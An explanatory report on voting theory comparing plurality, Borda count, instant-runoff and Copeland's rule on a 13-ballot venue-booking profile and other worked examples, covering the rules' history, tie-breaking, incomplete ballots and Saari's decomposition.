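# Plurality, Borda count, instant-runoff and Copeland compared on the same ballots

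## Ballots, voting rules and pairwise contests

A voting rule is a fixed procedure that turns several people's rankings of the same options into a winner or a set of tied winners. Plurality, the Borda count, instant-runoff and Copeland are four of the best known, and they can produce four different winners from the same rankings. Voting rules are most familiar from elections for public office, but they also apply to a committee making a hire or software acting for several people.

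Suppose that 13 colleagues ask one AI assistant to book a venue for their yearly meeting. Four venues are free, A, B, C and D, and each colleague sends in a ranking from best to worst. Nobody has agreed on a rule for combining the rankings, which are these:

| Colleagues | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | ADCB |
| 3 | ACDB |
| 4 | BDCA |
| 2 | CBDA |
| 1 | CDBA |

Six colleagues rank A first, the most for any venue, and the other seven all rank it last. No one ranks D first or last. There is a reasonable case for booking any of the four venues, and each of the four rules picks a different one. This kind of split does not depend on having so few ballots. *Voting Rules* (Procaccia and Singh, 2026) gives a profile of 100 ballots over five options on which plurality, Borda, instant-runoff and pairwise majorities also produce four different winners.

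### Ballots and profiles

The options are the things the group chooses among, here the venues. A ballot is one person's ranking of the options from best to worst, so ADCB is a ballot with A first and B last. The preference profile is the complete list of ballots in one decision. The table above is a profile of 13 ballots, and it records how many people sent each ranking but not who they were. These counts are enough for all four rules, because each rule gives every ballot the same weight.

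A voting rule has to produce a result for every possible profile, not just the one at hand. If the assistant read the 13 rankings, chose a venue and then looked for a counting method that favored it, it would not be applying a voting rule in this sense.

The rest of this report assumes that every ballot is complete, ranking all the options without ties. It also assumes that every ballot is sincere, meaning that people report the order they actually hold, although someone who can guess the other ballots may do better by misreporting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* also assumes sincere ballots for most of its comparison. A ranking doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. A colleague who finds A slightly better than D and one who could not bear D may both rank A above D. Ballots on which people approve or score options carry different information,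 but none of the four rules here uses them.

### Pairwise contests

A pairwise contest compares two options by how many ballots rank each above the other, regardless of where those ballots place the remaining options. N(x, y) is the number of ballots that rank x above y. In the venue profile, N(A, B) is 6 and N(B, A) is 7, so B beats A. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 contests, so four venues give six.

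An option that wins its pairwise contest against every other option is a Condorcet winner, and one that loses to every other option is a Condorcet loser. Both terms honor the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. A profile can have at most one Condorcet winner, since two of them would have to beat each other, and it may have none. The smallest example has three ballots:

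| Ballot | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | ABC |
| 2 | BCA |
| 3 | CAB |

Ballots 1 and 3 rank A above B, ballots 1 and 2 rank B above C, and ballots 2 and 3 rank C above A. Each option therefore beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. This is called a majority cycle, and it occurs here even though each ballot ranks the options in a consistent order. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it.

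Majorities can form a cycle even when the ballots are not symmetrical, as these three are. Barnett's *The French Connection* translates Condorcet's first example from the 1785 text. It has 60 voters and uneven majorities: A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) cites McGarvey's 1953 theorem that for any list of who beats whom, some profile with an odd number of voters produces exactly that list.

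### The four rules

Under plurality, the option that stands first on the most ballots wins. Nothing below first place affects the result.

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option below it on each ballot, and the highest total wins. A first place is worth m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and a last place nothing, so the four venues get 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each point stands for one rival beaten on one ballot. An option's total is therefore the number of votes it collects across all its pairwise contests:

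Borda(x) = the sum of N(x, y) over every other option y

The total also measures average position. If n people vote, the average position of x is m − Borda(x)/n, so the option with the most points ranks highest on average.

Instant-runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, passes its ballots to their next remaining choice, and repeats this until one option has a majority, meaning first place on more than half of the ballots. It is also called the Hare rule, the alternative vote and ranked-choice voting. Procaccia and Singh call the last name misleading, which is reasonable because the Borda count and Copeland's rule also use ranked ballots.

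The definition does not say what to do when options tie for fewest first places. In a five-ballot profile from Procaccia and Singh, the winner depends on how such a tie is handled. The ballots are two ABCD, one BCDA, one CBDA and one DBCA, so B, C and D tie with one first place each. If ties are broken alphabetically, B is removed first, then D, and C beats A by three ballots to two. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy removes all the tied options together, so A wins even though three of the five voters put it last. The 13 venue ballots produce no tie of this kind at any stage.

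Copeland's rule counts pairwise contests. The option that wins the most of them wins, and a tied contest counts half:

Copeland(x) = contests x wins + ½ × contests x ties

Grossi instead defines the score as wins minus losses. Both versions give the same order of options, because every option has m − 1 contests, so wins minus losses equals twice the score above minus (m − 1). A Condorcet winner scores the maximum, m − 1, and no other option can, so Copeland's rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one.

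Each rule has its own idea of what counts as evidence that the group supports an option:

| Rule | Evidence of support | What makes no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | First places | The order of everything below first place |
| Borda count | Average position | Whether the points come from many narrow wins or a few lopsided ones |
| Instant-runoff | First places after eliminations | A ballot's lower choices, for as long as a higher one remains |
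| Copeland | Number of majorities won | The size of each majority |

Borda and Copeland can both work from the same table of pairwise tallies. Borda adds up each option's tallies, while Copeland uses only the winner of each contest, so a 7 to 6 win counts the same as a 13 to 0 win. In a 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, C beats all three rivals, but it beats B by only 11 to 10. B loses only that contest and beats D by 21 to 0. Copeland elects C, while Borda elects B by 44 points to 38. Plurality and instant-runoff need the ballots because pairwise tallies don't show which option each voter ranked first.

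### Where the rules come from

Copeland's rule has the most recent name of the four but is the oldest apart from plurality. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher and missionary who died in 1316, wrote three texts on how clergy should elect their superiors. *Ramon Llull* (Colomer, 2013) describes how majority rule was then replacing the Church's older demand for unanimity. *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim, 2001) transcribes and translates all three texts. In the two earlier ones, one from before 1283 and one from about that year, the electors compare every pair of candidates, and the candidate who wins the most comparisons takes office. In the earliest text, the electors mark a dot beside the winner's letter, or beside both letters if the vote is tied. A tie is therefore worth a full point instead of half, which can change the result. A candidate with one win and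 two ties draws level with a candidate who has two wins and a loss if ties count half, but beats that candidate under Llull's scoring. With 13 ballots no contest can tie, so both ways of scoring give the same result.

Llull's method was slow because sixteen candidates require 120 comparisons, and Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that an election would have lasted 10 to 20 hours. Perhaps for that reason, the third text, from 1299, drops the full set of comparisons. Instead, the loser of each comparison leaves and the winner meets the next candidate, which takes only 15 votes but favors candidates who enter late. According to *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings* (Drton, Hägele and colleagues, 2001), these writings were later forgotten so thoroughly that the electoral literature before 1990 credited Llull's system to Condorcet.

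Awarding points by rank also has a medieval forerunner in the fifteenth-century writings of Nicholas of Cusa, but the method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French naval officer and engineer. Borda claimed to have presented the idea to the Academy of Sciences in 1770. Records survive only for a reading in July 1784, and the Academy printed the text in its volume for 1781. Barnett attributes the confusion over the dates to rivalry, because Condorcet had just announced a book on the same subject and Borda apparently wanted priority.

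In *On elections by ballot*, Borda criticizes plurality with an example of 21 electors, of whom 8 vote for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. A wins, but the other 13 electors all rank A last, so A would lose to either B or C by 13 to 8 and is therefore the Condorcet loser. Borda compares B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either. He proposed having each elector rank all the candidates and awarding points in equal steps. He justified the equal steps by arguing that a ballot reading ABC gives no reason to place B nearer to A than to C. This is an argument from ignorance, and not everyone will accept it, but it makes the rule's assumption explicit.

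Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785 makes the same complaint but rejects the remedy. Borda had noticed that an option's points equal the votes it collects in its pairwise contests. Condorcet used those votes only to decide who won each contest and then, in Barnett's account, discarded the totals. To resolve cycles, the *Essai* proposes setting aside the propositions with the weakest majorities, but the passage is so unclear that scholars have long disagreed over what it means. Modern textbooks omit that step and count the contests each option wins, as Llull did.

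Instant-runoff came out of nineteenth-century campaigns against wasted votes. According to a history on the website of the Proportional Representation Society of Australia, the French mathematician Gergonne proposed in 1820 that voters group themselves freely by opinion so that nobody's vote would be lost. In England, Thomas Hare published a scheme in 1859 in which ballots pass from one candidate to another, and John Stuart Mill praised it lavishly. Hare wanted to fill many seats in proportion to opinion, but the same transfer of ballots is instant-runoff when there is only one seat.

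Arthur Copeland proposed the Copeland rule in *A Reasonable Social Welfare Function* (1951), a mimeographed paper for a University of Michigan seminar. In the same year, the economist Kenneth Arrow published the theorem that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of fairness conditions. The historian Iain McLean, whom Barnett quotes, counts Arrow's as the fourth discovery of voting theory, after three that scholars had forgotten.

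### Why the trouble starts at three options

When there are only two options, all four rules reduce to majority rule. The option with more first places also has more Borda points, survives the runoff and wins the only pairwise contest. Majority rule has a strong claim to be the right rule in this case. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options and an odd number of voters, it is the only rule that always names a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never turns a winner into a loser because a voter ranked it higher.

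Grossi gives a short proof, which we can illustrate with the 13 colleagues. Suppose a rule lets option x win with 6 supporters against 7. Because the rule treats all voters alike and both options alike, the smaller side must win every 6-to-7 split. If one colleague then switches to x, x leads 7 to 6 and the other option wins, so x loses by gaining a supporter. The same argument rules out a minority win in any other split.

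With three or more options, "more than half of the group supports it" can mean different things. It can mean that more than half put the option first, which is often true of no option. It can also mean that more than half prefer it to each rival in turn, which is true of no option in a majority cycle. Borda worked out what share of first places guarantees an option the most points under the Borda count. With m options, more than (m − 1)/m of the voters must put it first, which is more than half for two options, two thirds for three and three quarters for four.

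For the 13 colleagues and their four venues, three quarters is 9.75, so a venue would need ten first places, and A has six. If only two venues had been free, whichever two they were, a majority would have preferred one to the other, and that venue would have won under all four rules.

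## Counting one set of ballots under all four rules

The 13 venue ballots are 3 ADCB, 3 ACDB, 4 BDCA, 2 CBDA and 1 CDBA. Plurality and instant-runoff both start by counting first places. A has 6, from the ADCB and ACDB ballots, B has 4, C has 3 and D has none. Plurality elects A on this tally alone.

Instant-runoff goes on, because a majority of 13 is 7 and A is one short. The count takes two eliminations:

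| Venue | First places | After D goes out | After C goes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | out |
| D | 0 | out | out |

D is eliminated first, and no ballots transfer because nobody ranked D first. C is eliminated next, with the fewest first places at 3. The 2 CBDA ballots transfer to B. The CDBA ballot ranks D second, but D is already out, so it also transfers to B. B then beats A by 7 to 6. A gains no ballots because everyone who did not rank A first ranked it last.

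### The pairwise table

For the Borda count and Copeland's rule, the counter can compare the venues two at a time. Take B and D. B stands above D on the 4 BDCA and 2 CBDA ballots, which makes 6, and D stands above B on the other 7, so D wins the contest. The other five contests work the same way. Each cell below gives the number of ballots that rank the row's venue above the column's venue:

| | A | B | C | D | Row sum (Borda) | Contests won (Copeland) |
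| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| B | 7 | – | 4 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 9 | – | 6 | 22 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 | – | 21 | 3 |

Borda elects C with 22 points, one more than D. Copeland elects D, which wins all three of its contests.

The row sums match the scores from the usual method of awarding points by position. C has 3 first places, 3 second places and 7 third places, so it gets 9 + 6 + 7 = 22 points. Two checks catch most counting slips. The two cells for any pair of venues must add up to 13, and the Borda scores must add up to 78, because each of the 13 ballots is worth 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points.

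D is the Condorcet winner, beating every other venue by only 7 to 6. A, the plurality winner, is the Condorcet loser, losing to every other venue by the same margin. Copeland's full ranking by contests won is D, C, B, A, the reverse of plurality's ranking by first places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Borda's 21-elector example shows the same reversal, since C also beats B there by 13 to 8.

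### What to ask each person

The pairwise table alone is not enough to determine the plurality or instant-runoff winner. The ballots ACDB and BDCA are opposites, so together they add one vote to each side of every pairwise contest. Any other pair of opposite ballots does the same, so replacing one pair with another leaves the table unchanged but can change the first-place counts.

The venue profile contains three such pairs. Replacing them with 3 DABC and 3 CBAD ballots gives 3 ADCB, 1 BDCA, 2 CBDA, 1 CDBA, 3 DABC and 3 CBAD. The pairwise table is the same as before, so Borda still elects C and Copeland still elects D. But the first places are now A 3, B 1, C 6 and D 3, so plurality elects C instead of A. The instant-runoff winner also changes. B is eliminated and its ballot passes to D, then A is eliminated and its 3 ballots pass to D, and D beats C by 7 to 6.

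The rules therefore call for different questions:

| Rule | What each person must supply |
| --- | --- |
| Plurality | A first choice |
| Instant-runoff | A ranking down to next-to-last place, or a fresh choice whenever their current option goes out |
| Borda count | A complete ranking, or an answer for every pair |
| Copeland | A complete ranking, or an answer for every pair |

A group that can meet more than once could run instant-runoff with fewer questions than a full ranking requires. The 13 colleagues would have given their first choices, and then the three who chose C would have chosen between A and B. Borda and Copeland need the same information, which six shows of hands, one for each pair of venues, would supply if each person's answers were consistent with a single ranking. Asking people to rank only their top three of the four venues would collect the same information as a full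 ranking, because the remaining venue must be last.

### Malkevitch's 55 ballots

The best-known example of this kind is larger and has five options. Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, put it to students as a class question, asking who should win and whether they were still happy with plurality after studying it. These are the ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 18 | ADECB |
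| 12 | BEDCA |
| 10 | CBEDA |
| 9 | DCEBA |
| 4 | EBDCA |
| 2 | ECDBA |

The same method of counting gives this table:

| | A | B | C | D | E | First places | Borda | Copeland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 | 0 |
| B | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 | 12 | 101 | 1 |
| C | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 | 10 | 107 | 2 |
| D | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 | 9 | 136 | 3 |
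| E | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | – | 6 | 134 | 4 |

Plurality elects A, Borda elects D by 136 points to 134, and Copeland elects E, which has the fewest first-place votes. Here too, the plurality order is the reverse of the Copeland order.

Instant-runoff elects C. A majority is 28 ballots. E goes out first, and its 6 ballots split 4 to B and 2 to C, leaving A on 18, B on 16, C on 12 and D on 9. D goes out next, and all 9 of its ballots pass to C. C now has 21, and B, which began in second place, is last with 16. B's ballots all pass to C, because every one of them ranks A last and D and E are already out. C wins by 37 to 18.

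Only B does not win under any of the four rules. *Voting and Elections*, a web column of the American Mathematical Society, adds a fifth method, the top-two runoff, under which B does win. The runoff keeps the two options with the most first-place votes, here A and B, and B beats A by 37 to 18. Every option therefore wins under one of five methods that people have seriously proposed.

Examples with four winners can be much smaller than this. The blog post *the worst election* (2016) describes using linear programming, a standard optimization technique, to search for minimal profiles of this kind. One result has 13 ballots: 6 ACBD, 3 BDCA, 3 DBCA and 1 CDBA. Plurality elects A, Borda B, Copeland C and instant-runoff D. If B, C and D are renamed C, D and B, the pairwise table is identical to the venue table, but the Copeland winner has one first place, compared with none in the venue example.

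In Malkevitch's example, D and E would have tied under the Borda count, with 135 points each, if just one of the 18 voters who ranked the candidates ADECB had put E above D.

### Breaking ties

A group needs to choose a tie-breaking method before anyone sees the ballots, because afterwards everyone can see which option each method would favor. Under plurality, Borda and Copeland, a tie comes at the end of the count, and the tie-break decides which of the leaders wins. Instant-runoff can also have ties for last place partway through the count, which are easier to overlook because the tied options may all look like losers.

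Procaccia and Singh's five ballots (2 ABCD, 1 BCDA, 1 CBDA and 1 DBCA) are a good test of tie-breaking conventions for instant-runoff. B, C and D tie for last place in the first round. C wins if B is eliminated first, but B wins if C or D is.

One convention is a fixed priority list. *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (2013) defines it as a single order over all possible options, in which x keeps its priority over y whichever other options are running. This is easy to program and always gives the same answer. However, it favors some options over others for no good reason, and the rule must also specify whether to eliminate the tied option listed first or the one listed last. With an alphabetical list, C wins if the first is eliminated, and B wins if the last is.

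Drawing lots treats the options evenly. In the five-ballot profile, it gives B a two-thirds chance of winning and C a one-third chance. The *Maine Revised Statutes* require officials to break last-place ties in any round by lot, record the result, and use it again in a recount. Otherwise, officials could draw a different lot in the recount and get a different winner from identical ballots.

Under Australian rules, officials generally try a countback first. According to *The Australian Vote* (2025), they return to the most recent stage at which the tied candidates had different totals and favor whoever was ahead then. They draw lots only if no earlier stage separates the candidates. In the five-ballot profile, the tie comes in the first round, so there is no earlier stage to compare.

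Removing all the tied options at once is safe only if together they hold fewer first places than the next option up. In that case, none of them could overtake it, and they would all be eliminated before it anyway. In the five-ballot profile, the tied options hold 3 first places against A's 2, so the condition fails, and no sequence of single eliminations would elect A.

The remaining approach is to break the tie in every possible way and report everyone who wins at least once, which here means B and C. Researchers call this parallel-universes tie-breaking. Computing it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every profile, but this seems to matter little in practice. Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking*, ran a search on 315 real profiles with complete rankings, and the slowest took 0.06 seconds. The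 method shows whether the tie affected the result, but it does not choose between the winners it finds, so the group still needs a lot or a list to pick one.

Copeland's rule also needs a value for a tied contest. Half a point is the usual choice, but any value from zero to one defines a version of the rule. A second profile in *the worst election* shows how this value can affect the result. Its 20 ballots are 6 ABDC, 5 CABD, 5 DCBA, 2 BCAD and 2 BDCA. A wins two contests, while B and C each win one and tie with each other at 10 to 10. If a tie is worth half a point, A wins with 2 points, while B and C have 1½ each. If a tie is worth a full point, as in Llull's earliest text, all three tie with 2 points.

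The tie-breaking rule should also cover ties among more than two options. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) quotes an Alabama statute that has a sheriff draw lots when "the two highest candidates" tie but does not provide for a three-way tie.

### How often ties happen

Xia also counted ties in 307 profiles of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data:

| Rule | Tied profiles |
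| --- | --- |
| Borda count | 1.6% |
| Copeland | 2.6% |
| Plurality | 4.6% |
| Instant-runoff | 7.5% |

For instant-runoff, a profile counts as tied if different ways of breaking ties during the count lead to different winners. Wang and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, 9.2%, for profiles from the same library. Borda's low rate is expected because the rule has many possible totals. The percentages will not carry over to public elections, where ties become less likely as the number of votes grows, and Xia warns against applying them there.

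Copeland's place in this table is surprising, because in theory it should tie the most. Xia proved that if every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely, the chance of a tie under plurality, Borda or instant-runoff falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so four times as many voters means about half the chance of a tie. Under Copeland, the chance levels off above zero.

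Copeland scores are small whole or half numbers, and without a Condorcet winner they tend to bunch together. Suppose there is no Condorcet winner and no contest is tied. With three options, each must have exactly one win. With four, the six contests produce six wins and no option has more than two, so the wins must divide as 2, 2, 2, 0 or as 2, 2, 1, 1, and at least two options share the lead. A single leader is possible only with five or more options. With five, for example, the wins could be 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1.

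*Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) reports a simulation consistent with this. It generated 10,000 profiles without a Condorcet winner for each number of options from three to ten, with 75 voters in each profile. Copeland tied every time with three or four options, 8,656 times with five, and 5,041 times with ten. The paper calls this rate unacceptable and argues that a tie-breaker used so often would amount to a different voting rule.

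That objection is fair for profiles with a majority cycle at the top, but such cycles seem to be rare in real profiles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) found a Condorcet winner in most of the elections it gathered, which probably explains why Copeland does so well on the PrefLib data. Anyone adopting Copeland for three or four options should still choose the tie-breaker carefully, because it will decide the result whenever such a cycle occurs.

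### Incomplete ballots

People often rank only a few options, either because the form allows no more or because they stop caring. Suppose the 13 colleagues had given only their top two venues. The ballots would be 3 AD, 3 AC, 4 BD, 2 CB and 1 CD, and the results would look quite different:

| Rule | Complete rankings | Top two only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | A | A |
| Instant-runoff | B | A and B tie |
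| Borda count | C | A |
| Copeland | D | A |

In the instant-runoff count, the CD ballot is exhausted once C and D are both eliminated, and A and B finish on 6 each. Under Borda, with no points for unlisted venues, A has 18 points, B and D have 16 each and C has 15. In the pairwise contests, A now ties with B and beats both C and D. The shorter form hides that seven people rank A last, and it makes A, the Condorcet loser on the full rankings, look like a consensus choice. Apart from the tie, it also removes any sign that the rules disagree.

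*Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) shows that with k options, cutting the same rankings to length 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1 can produce a different instant-runoff winner at each length, even if no two vote counts are ever equal. Without ties, this requires at least (2k³ − 5k² + 3k)/2 ballots, which is 9 for three options and 30 for four.

When some ballots list no remaining candidate, an instant-runoff winner can have a majority of the ballots still in the count but not of all ballots cast. In an example from *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), A, B and C have 180, 170 and 130 first-place votes. C is eliminated, 50 of its ballots pass to A and 70 to B, and the last 10 list nobody else. B wins by 240 to 230. Those 240 ballots are a majority of the 470 still in the count but exactly half of the 480 cast, so a group that requires more than half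 of all ballots cast would have no winner.

For pairwise contests the usual convention is that a listed option beats an unlisted one, and that a ballot counts for neither side when it lists neither option. Borda is harder because someone has to decide what the missing places are worth. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, compare three answers:

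- **Untreated:** listed options get their normal points and unlisted ones get nothing.
- **Averaged:** listed options get their normal points and the unlisted ones share what is left equally.
- **Modified:** a ballot that lists k options gives k points to the first of them, k − 1 to the second and so on, so a short ballot carries less weight.

The choice of how to score incomplete ballots can decide an election. In the 2022 race for Alaska's House District 6, 5,740 of the 9,519 ballots listed only one of the three candidates. I calculated the totals below from Fox and Bruyns's table of ballots, giving 2, 1 and 0 points on any ballot that lists at least two candidates. Fox and Bruyns give 3, 2 and 1 points on a complete ballot, which changes the totals but not the winners.

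| Treatment | Points on a one-name ballot | Vance | Flora | Bryant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 2, 0, 0 | 10,343 | 9,336 | 3,138 |
| Averaged | 2, ½, ½ | 11,259.5 | 11,352 | 5,945.5 |
| Modified | 1, 0, 0 | 6,436 | 7,628 | 3,013 |

Vance was the first choice on 52% of the ballots but wins only under the untreated count. Most of Vance's supporters listed nobody else. On each of those ballots, averaging gives Flora half a point, and the modified count halves Vance's points.

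On this scale, the untreated and averaged scores are both row sums in the pairwise table. When a ballot lists neither of two options, the untreated score adds nothing to either side, while the averaged score adds half a vote to each. Copeland gives the same result both ways, because adding the same amount to both sides cannot change who wins a contest. Vance beats Flora by 5,001 to 4,393 and Bryant by 5,342 to 2,469, and remains the Copeland winner.

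None of the three is neutral. Averaging fits best if voters are indifferent among the options they leave out, since every ballot then carries the same total number of points. The untreated count fits better if voters leave out options they reject. The modified count rewards voters for ranking more options, which is reasonable with four venues but less so in the race with the most candidates in Fox and Bruyns's data, which may have had as many as 66.

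Real ballots also contain mistakes. Fox and Bruyns kept only the first appearance of a candidate listed twice, closed up skipped ranks, and cut a ballot off at any rank that held two names. They also dropped write-in candidates, who never had more than 1.6% of first places in their data. Dropping write-ins is usually harmless, but *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes a race in which a handful of write-in ballots made the difference between the instant-runoff winner and the winner of a top-two runoff. In one Borda count of the same race, the top two candidates had 29,329 and 29,190 points, a gap of only 139.

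Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem. Boehmer and Schaar deleted voters and options from each of their elections until every remaining voter had ranked every remaining option, so that no ranking contained a guess. A group making a real decision can't delete its members, but it can draw up a short list that everyone is willing to rank in full.

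## What makes the rules pick different winners

The four rules disagree mostly because some groups of ballots are a tie under one rule but not under another. To see this, one can start with a few ballots on which all four rules agree, add such a group, and count again.

### Opposed ballots and the center squeeze

All four rules elect B on the ballots BAC, BCA and ABC. B has two of the three first places, leads the Borda count with 5 points to A's 3 and C's 1, and wins both of its pairwise contests.

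Now add pairs of opposed ballots, one reading ABC and the other CBA. As with the opposite venue ballots, the pairwise margins stay the same, and each option gains 2 Borda points. After three pairs, B still beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3, and it leads A by 11 Borda points to 9. First places are another matter:

| Opposed pairs added | First places (A, B, C) | Plurality | Instant-runoff | Borda and Copeland |
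| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 2, 0 | B | B | B |
| 1 | 2, 2, 1 | A and B tie | B | B |
| 2 | 3, 2, 2 | A | A or B, depending on the tie-break | B |
| 3 | 4, 2, 3 | A | A | B |

Each pair of opposed ballots ranks A first once, C first once and B second twice. Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 point for first place, s for second and nothing for last. A and C then get 1 point each from the pair, and B gets 2s. These scores are equal only if s is one half, which is the Borda count on a different scale. *Three Party Elections*, a tutorial from the Mathematical Association of America, covers values of s both below and above one half. Opposed ballots help A and C when s is below one half, and B when it is above. Plurality sets s to zero, the value that most favors A and C.

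With three options, this pattern is quick to check because an option's first places equal half the difference between its Borda points and its second places. On the nine ballots, B has 11 points and 7 second places, so it has only 2 first places. A Borda winner that loses under plurality has more second places and fewer first places than the plurality winner.

Instant-runoff has the same weakness in its first round. B has the fewest first places, so it is eliminated. One of its two ballots passes to A and the other to C, and A wins by 5 to 4. The count never compares A with B, although B would have beaten A. With three options, a Condorcet winner that survives the first elimination always wins, because the last round is a pairwise contest.

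When A is on the left, C on the right and B in between, voters on the left rank ABC and voters on the right rank CBA, so a polarized electorate consists largely of pairs of opposite ballots. B is acceptable to both sides but has few first places, so instant-runoff eliminates it before it can collect any second choices. Election reformers call this the center squeeze. Near-identical options can also split first places, but that is a separate problem.

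The squeeze can remove a fairly popular option. *An introduction to social choice theory* (Massart, 2025) gives an example with 100 ballots and five options. C beats every rival head-to-head, the closest by 51 to 49, and ranks third or higher on every ballot. But it has only 11 first places, the fewest of the five, so instant-runoff removes it first. Venue D is a more extreme case, with no first places. For instant-runoff to elect D, three of the four colleagues who ranked the venues BDCA would have to move it to first place. If only two did, B and D would tie for last place in the first round.

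The mathematician Donald Saari argues that ballots with opposite rankings should cancel. *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari 1999) gives a profile of 5 ACB, 3 ABC, 5 BCA and 3 CBA ballots. Plurality ranks A first with 8 votes, B second with 5 and C last with 3. If every voter reversed their ballot, the profile would be the same, so plurality would produce the same ranking. It is hard to defend a rule that gives the same order for a set of opinions and for their exact opposites.

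Risse (2005) mentions an objection even here, in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, but does not pursue it. With one ABC ballot and one CBA ballot, A and C each come last once, which could count in favor of B. But that would be a reason to rank B above A and C, and plurality ranks it below them.

### Cyclic ballots

The second kind of group changes the pairwise contests but not the Borda ranking. For example, A wins under all four rules when there are 3 ABC and 2 BAC ballots. Each added copy of the set BAC, ACB, CBA gives every option one more first place and 3 more Borda points, because each option stands first, second and last once in the set. But the set is a majority cycle in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, so each copy changes the margin in all three contests by one vote.

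| Sets added | B against A | B against C | Borda count | Copeland | Instant-runoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2–3 | 5–0 | A | A | A |
| 1 | 4–4 | 6–2 | A | A and B tie | A and B tie |
| 2 | 6–5 | 7–4 | A | B | B |
| 6 | 14–9 | 11–12 | A | All three tie | B |

With two sets there are 11 ballots, and B is now the Condorcet winner. Borda still elects A, by 14 points to 13, and so does plurality, by 5 first places to 4. Instant-runoff now elects B because its last round is between A and B, and more voters prefer B.

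Saari shows that opposed and cyclic ballots account for every disagreement of this kind among three options. A profile of three options is a list of six numbers, one for each possible ranking, and Saari splits any such list into four parts:

| Part | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Add ABC and ACB, remove BCA and CBA | Plurality, Borda and pairwise majorities all move toward A |
| Reversal | Add ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA, remove two BAC and two CAB | Plurality moves toward A, while Borda and the pairwise margins stay the same |
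| Condorcet | Add ABC, BCA and CAB, remove ACB, CBA and BAC | The pairwise margins move in a circle, while plurality and Borda stay the same |
| Kernel | Add one ballot of each ranking | No margin or lead changes |

All the rules agree on the Basic part alone. The Reversal part causes every difference between plurality and Borda, and the Condorcet part causes every difference between Borda and the pairwise majorities. Both parts affect instant-runoff, because its first elimination depends on first-place votes and its last round on a pairwise margin. *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory* (2007) rederives the link between Borda and pairwise voting using more abstract algebra and extends it to partial rankings.

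These parts can contain fractions of a ballot and negative ballots, and even a single ABC ballot contains some of each part, so they are not groups of actual voters. Crossing out whole ballots therefore finds them only approximately. For example, with 3 ABC ballots and 2 BCA ballots, A beats both rivals, but Borda elects B by 7 points to 6. These ballots contain no complete cyclic set to cross out because no one voted CAB.

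The pairwise margins give an exact test for a Condorcet part. Without one, the margins add up, so if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 5, A beats C by 6. In the five-ballot example, A beats C by only 1. The Condorcet part is the average of the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A, counting a defeat as negative. Here that is (1 + 5 − 1)/3, or 5/3. Subtracting 5/3 from each of these margins turns A's one-vote lead over B into a lead of 2/3 for B, which agrees with the Borda count.

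### The argument over whether cyclic sets should cancel

Saari regards a cyclic set of three ballots as a tie, because each option holds each position once. If such sets cancel out, A should win on the 11 ballots, because B leads only when the six added ballots are counted.

Saari also argues that a pairwise count loses information, because it treats each contest separately and ignores the fact that each voter has a consistent order. The rankings BAC, ACB and CBA produce majorities of 2 to 1 for B over A, A over C and C over B. Saari finds five ways in which three voters could produce those tallies, and only one of them consists of the three actual rankings. In three of the others, two voters hold opposite rankings and the third voter's preferences form the same cycle as the majorities. In the last, two voters have that cycle and the third has its reverse. A cycle would be a reasonable result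 in those four cases, but their tallies are identical to those from the actual rankings. Saari concludes that pairwise voting partly drops the assumption that voters are rational, and that a conflict between the two winners counts against the Condorcet winner.

Condorcet's own example against Borda has 81 ballots, made up of 30 ABC, 1 ACB, 29 BAC, 10 BCA, 10 CAB and 1 CBA. A beats B by 41 to 40 and is the Condorcet winner, but Borda elects B by 109 points to 101. No scoring rule can elect A unless it gives more points for second place than for first. Following Saari, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside the ballots that form cycles, which are ten sets of ABC, BCA and CAB and one set of ACB, CBA and BAC. That leaves 20 ABC and 28 BAC ballots, on which B is the clear choice.

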